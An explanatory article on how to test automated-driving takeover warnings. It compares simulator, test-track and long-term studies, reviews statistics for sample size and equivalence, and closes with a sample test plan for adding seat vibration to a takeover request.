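Researchers can use online videos to test with hundreds of people whether they understand a graphic or prefer one version to another. The videos cannot show how well someone takes over driving, because viewers have nothing to steer. Virtual reality lets people look around, so it is better for testing a light strip or an outline beside the car. But headsets limit the field of view, can make people feel sick, and do not expose them to the danger of a real drive.

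Researchers can use simulators to measure how people respond to a hazard, and a track test adds a real car's motion and noise. Public roads have real traffic, but researchers cannot safely stage a near-crash there. They often use a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a hidden human drives while participants believe the car is driving itself. This method can test how people respond to an alert, but not how often a real system would give false alerts.

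Albers compared two of these settings, with 52 people in a fixed simulator and 61 others in a car on a test track. In each setting, about half the participants used alerts that followed published guidelines and included sounds and lights on the steering wheel. The others used alerts designed to break eight of the guidelines, with takeover requests shown only on the instrument display. The car began emergency braking if the driver had not taken over within 20 seconds of one request or 6 seconds of another.

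| Average takeover time | Simulator | Test track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds' notice, good design | 14.53 s | 12.16 s |
| 20 seconds' notice, poor design | 15.76 s | 17.51 s |
| 6 seconds' notice, good design | 4.90 s | 3.49 s |
| 6 seconds' notice, poor design | 6.14 s | 9.07 s |

Drivers were faster with the good design in both settings. The simulator therefore had relative validity, meaning that it ranked the designs in the same order as a real car. It did not have absolute validity, which would require the times to match. With 6 seconds' notice, the gap between the designs was 1.2 seconds in the simulator and 5.6 seconds on the track. No single correction could convert simulator times into track times, because drivers were faster on the track than in the simulator with the good design but slower with the poor one.

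Albers concludes that designers should find and fix problems in a simulator first, since they are likely to be worse in a real car. The track tests took place at low speed on straight lanes without other traffic, so they are only a partial guide to ordinary roads. The setting also affected how often participants were reminded to hold the wheel during partial automation, with 44 reminders on the track and 2 in the simulator, although two people accounted for 18 of the 44.

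Results also differ between simulators. A statistical model in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) linked more realistic simulators to shorter takeover times. But it also linked urgent requests to slower takeovers in those simulators, which the researchers found implausible, so other differences between the experiments may have influenced the results. Real cars don't provide a single correct figure either, since average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds among the four manufacturers whose tests Liang and colleagues compare.

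### What changes after the first drive

As part of L3Pilot, a European project that tested automated driving, Metz and colleagues had drivers use the simulated Level 3 system on six days. Drivers could turn the automation on and off and bring anything they wanted to read, watch or eat. The researchers compared the four shorter drives, in sessions 1, 2, 4 and 6.

Trust and perceived safety rose over the first four sessions, and trust then fell slightly. The share of automated driving time that people spent on activities using their hands rose from 32 percent in the first session to 63 percent in the last, while the share spent looking at the road fell from 30 to 20 percent. Takeovers did not improve. A one-drive experiment would therefore have tested the takeover request on people who watched the road more and had their hands free more often than they would a few drives later.

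Metz, Wörle and colleagues report in *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences* that trust also grew with use in other L3Pilot studies. The paper covers repeated use in a simulator, a Wizard of Oz car and automated cars on the road. Changes in how people take over are less consistent. In a simulator study of 61 drivers, Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2021) found that whether responses to takeover requests changed over six sessions depended strongly on the level of automation (Level 3 or Level 4).

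*A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2019) found some improvement over five days. Drivers' steering was unstable just after they took over, but it became steadier during the week and after they received advice on regaining awareness of the road. Their trust kept rising even after an unexpected emergency handover on the fourth day.

People also get better at operating the system itself. In *Learning to use automation*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019) found that this improvement follows a power law, with large gains at first and smaller ones later. For example, if the time to complete a step is proportional to the attempt number raised to the power of −0.3, the second attempt takes 19 percent less time than the first, and the tenth takes half as long as the first. The link between the design people prefer and the one they use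 best also changed with practice, so a preference after one drive is a weak basis for choosing an alert.

Tests with repeated sessions need a comparison group because people's behavior may change for reasons unrelated to the warning. In a road study, the AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* found that drivers did more side tasks as they got used to the research cars. This increase did not depend on whether the automation was on, so the drivers may have just become more comfortable doing other things in those cars.

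### When a signal is sent and when people notice it

The peppermint study by Wang and colleagues shows how to report a troubled experiment without claiming too much. The researchers planned for 18 people to take three simulated drives each. In one drive, the takeover request was only a beep. In the other two, software also prompted an experimenter to release the scent, either at the moment of the beep or 3 seconds before it. Technical faults left 33 usable trials of the 54 planned, and only two people had usable trials for all three arrangements.

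| Result | Beep only | Release signal with beep | Release signal 3 s earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usable trials | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| People who reported the scent | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Average takeover time | 3.78 s | 3.18 s | 2.12 s |
| Average minimum time to collision | 2.36 s | 1.88 s | 2.98 s |
| Collisions | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Perceived effectiveness, 1 to 7 | 4.08 | 5.09 | 4.57 |

The early signal seems to have worked best, with the fastest takeovers and the lowest share of collisions. But the researchers tested each arrangement only in its own scenario, so an easier hazard could explain the result. Their records of the faults were also incomplete, so they could not rule out that the lost trials differed from the rest. The average takeover time for the early signal comes from only six trials.

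Wang and colleagues therefore treat the pattern as an idea for a better experiment, not as a ranking of the timings. That experiment would test every arrangement in every scenario. Opinions were a poor guide here too, because the arrangement people rated most effective had the smallest average safety margin.

The software recorded when it gave the signal, not when the scent arrived. After the signal, the experimenter had to press the spray, the scent had to cross the cabin, and the participant had to notice it. In a pilot test, people reported the smell about 3 seconds after the spray. If the delay was the same in the main experiment, the "early" scent reached people at about the same time as the beep. The scent released with the beep would have arrived roughly 3 seconds after the beep, when many drivers had already taken over.

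Other signals have shorter delays, but these can still matter. A vibration motor takes a moment to reach full strength, and wireless headphones can delay a beep by a tenth of a second or more. Huang and Pitts found that adding vibration to light and sound saved 0.18 seconds, and an equipment delay could create or hide a difference of that size. Researchers can measure these delays by placing a microphone, a light sensor and a motion sensor where the driver sits and recording when each signal arrives.

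### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people find one warning more annoying than another, and each participant tries both. The effect size is the average difference between a person's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect with the usual 5 percent significance test, the approximate number of people needed is

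*n* = (2.8 / effect size)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the 5 percent threshold, and 0.84, from the 80 percent chance. For an effect of 0.38 standard deviations, (2.8 / 0.38)² is 54.3, so the study needs about 55 people.

With 20 people, the chance of detecting the same effect is only a little over one in three. The observed effect would have to be at least 0.47 standard deviations to be significant, so any study of this size that found the effect would overstate it. If each person tried only one warning, the study would need about 109 people per group to detect a difference of 0.38 standard deviations between groups.

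Testing for rare failures takes far more trials. If 60 drivers each receive one request and nobody misses it, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. When no failures occur, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate, so supporting a claim of less than 1 percent takes about 300 trials.

### Why finding no difference does not make two designs equal

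A non-significant result is consistent with two designs being equally good, but it may also be consistent with a difference that matters. In *Light Virtual Reality systems for the training of conditionally automated vehicle drivers* (2018), people who had trained with a headset later took over in 3.16 seconds on average, and people who had trained in a simulator took 3.17. These nearly identical averages do not show how large a difference the experiment could have missed.

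An equivalence test starts with the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Suppose an assessor decides in advance that this is 0.3 seconds of takeover time. The two designs count as equivalent if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.3 and 0.3 seconds. There are several possible results:

- A difference of 0.05 seconds, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.35, is inconclusive. It is not significant, but one design could still be more than 0.3 seconds slower.
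- The same difference with an interval from −0.07 to 0.17 shows equivalence. Getting an interval this narrow would take about six times as many people.
- A difference of 0.15 seconds, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.25, is statistically significant but still too small to matter.

Albers's comparison of simulator and track could not establish whether the two settings differed or were equivalent in how often drivers were in the correct driving mode. The difference just missed significance (*p* = .051), and so did the test for equivalence within half a standard deviation (*p* = .065).

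Averaging over several alert designs can also make simulator and track results look more alike than they are. With 6 seconds' notice, the average takeover time across both designs was about 5.5 seconds in the simulator and 5.8 on the track. These averages were close because drivers took over faster on the track than in the simulator with the good design, but more slowly with the poor one. For this reason, Albers did not run an equivalence test on takeover times.

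### A test plan for one takeover warning

Suppose a carmaker wants to add seat vibration to a takeover request that uses a beep and a light. It should compare the new request with the old one rather than with no alert, because almost any alert would work better than none.

1. Sixty drivers try both requests in a simulator, half starting with each. Both give 10 seconds' notice, and both appear equally often before a closed lane and a broken-down car. Drivers read on a handheld phone and earn money for correct answers about the text, so they have a reason to stay absorbed. Sensors in the seat record when each signal arrives.
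2. Fifty other drivers use only the new request, in five sessions over two weeks. For a random half of them, one request in four is a false alarm on a clear road. The other half get no false alarms, which shows how much people change through practice alone. With 25 people in each group, the comparison can detect only a large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations.
3. Twenty drivers try both requests on a test track, with a soft dummy car as the obstacle. This group is too small for a precise comparison but could reveal a serious problem that the simulator missed.

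The carmaker should write down the pass marks before the first drive. It should also set the test conditions in advance, as IIHS does in its protocol for partial automation, which specifies the car's settings, dry weather and daylight, and requires the tester to repeat a run if a hand leaves the wheel at the wrong moment. The IIHS tests use a driver who follows a script, but a takeover request also needs testing on people who do not know what is coming. The pass marks below are examples.

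| Question | Pass mark |
| --- | --- |
| Do drivers respond? | None of the 60 misses the first request with vibration |
| Is the safety margin as good as before? | The 90 percent interval rules out a loss of more than 0.2 seconds in average minimum time to collision |
| Do they drive well afterwards? | Experts rate no more takeovers as critical than with the old request |
| Do false alarms make them ignore it? | Nobody ignores the first real request after a false one |
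| Is it too annoying? | After the fifth session, average annoyance is at most 4 out of 7 in both groups, and at most one driver in ten would switch it off |

The experts should watch the videos without sound and without knowing which request the driver received. The researchers should account for every planned trial, including those lost to faults, so that nobody can leave out trials with bad results. If the request passes on safety but fails on annoyance, the carmaker should soften the vibration and repeat the tests with new drivers and the same pass marks.
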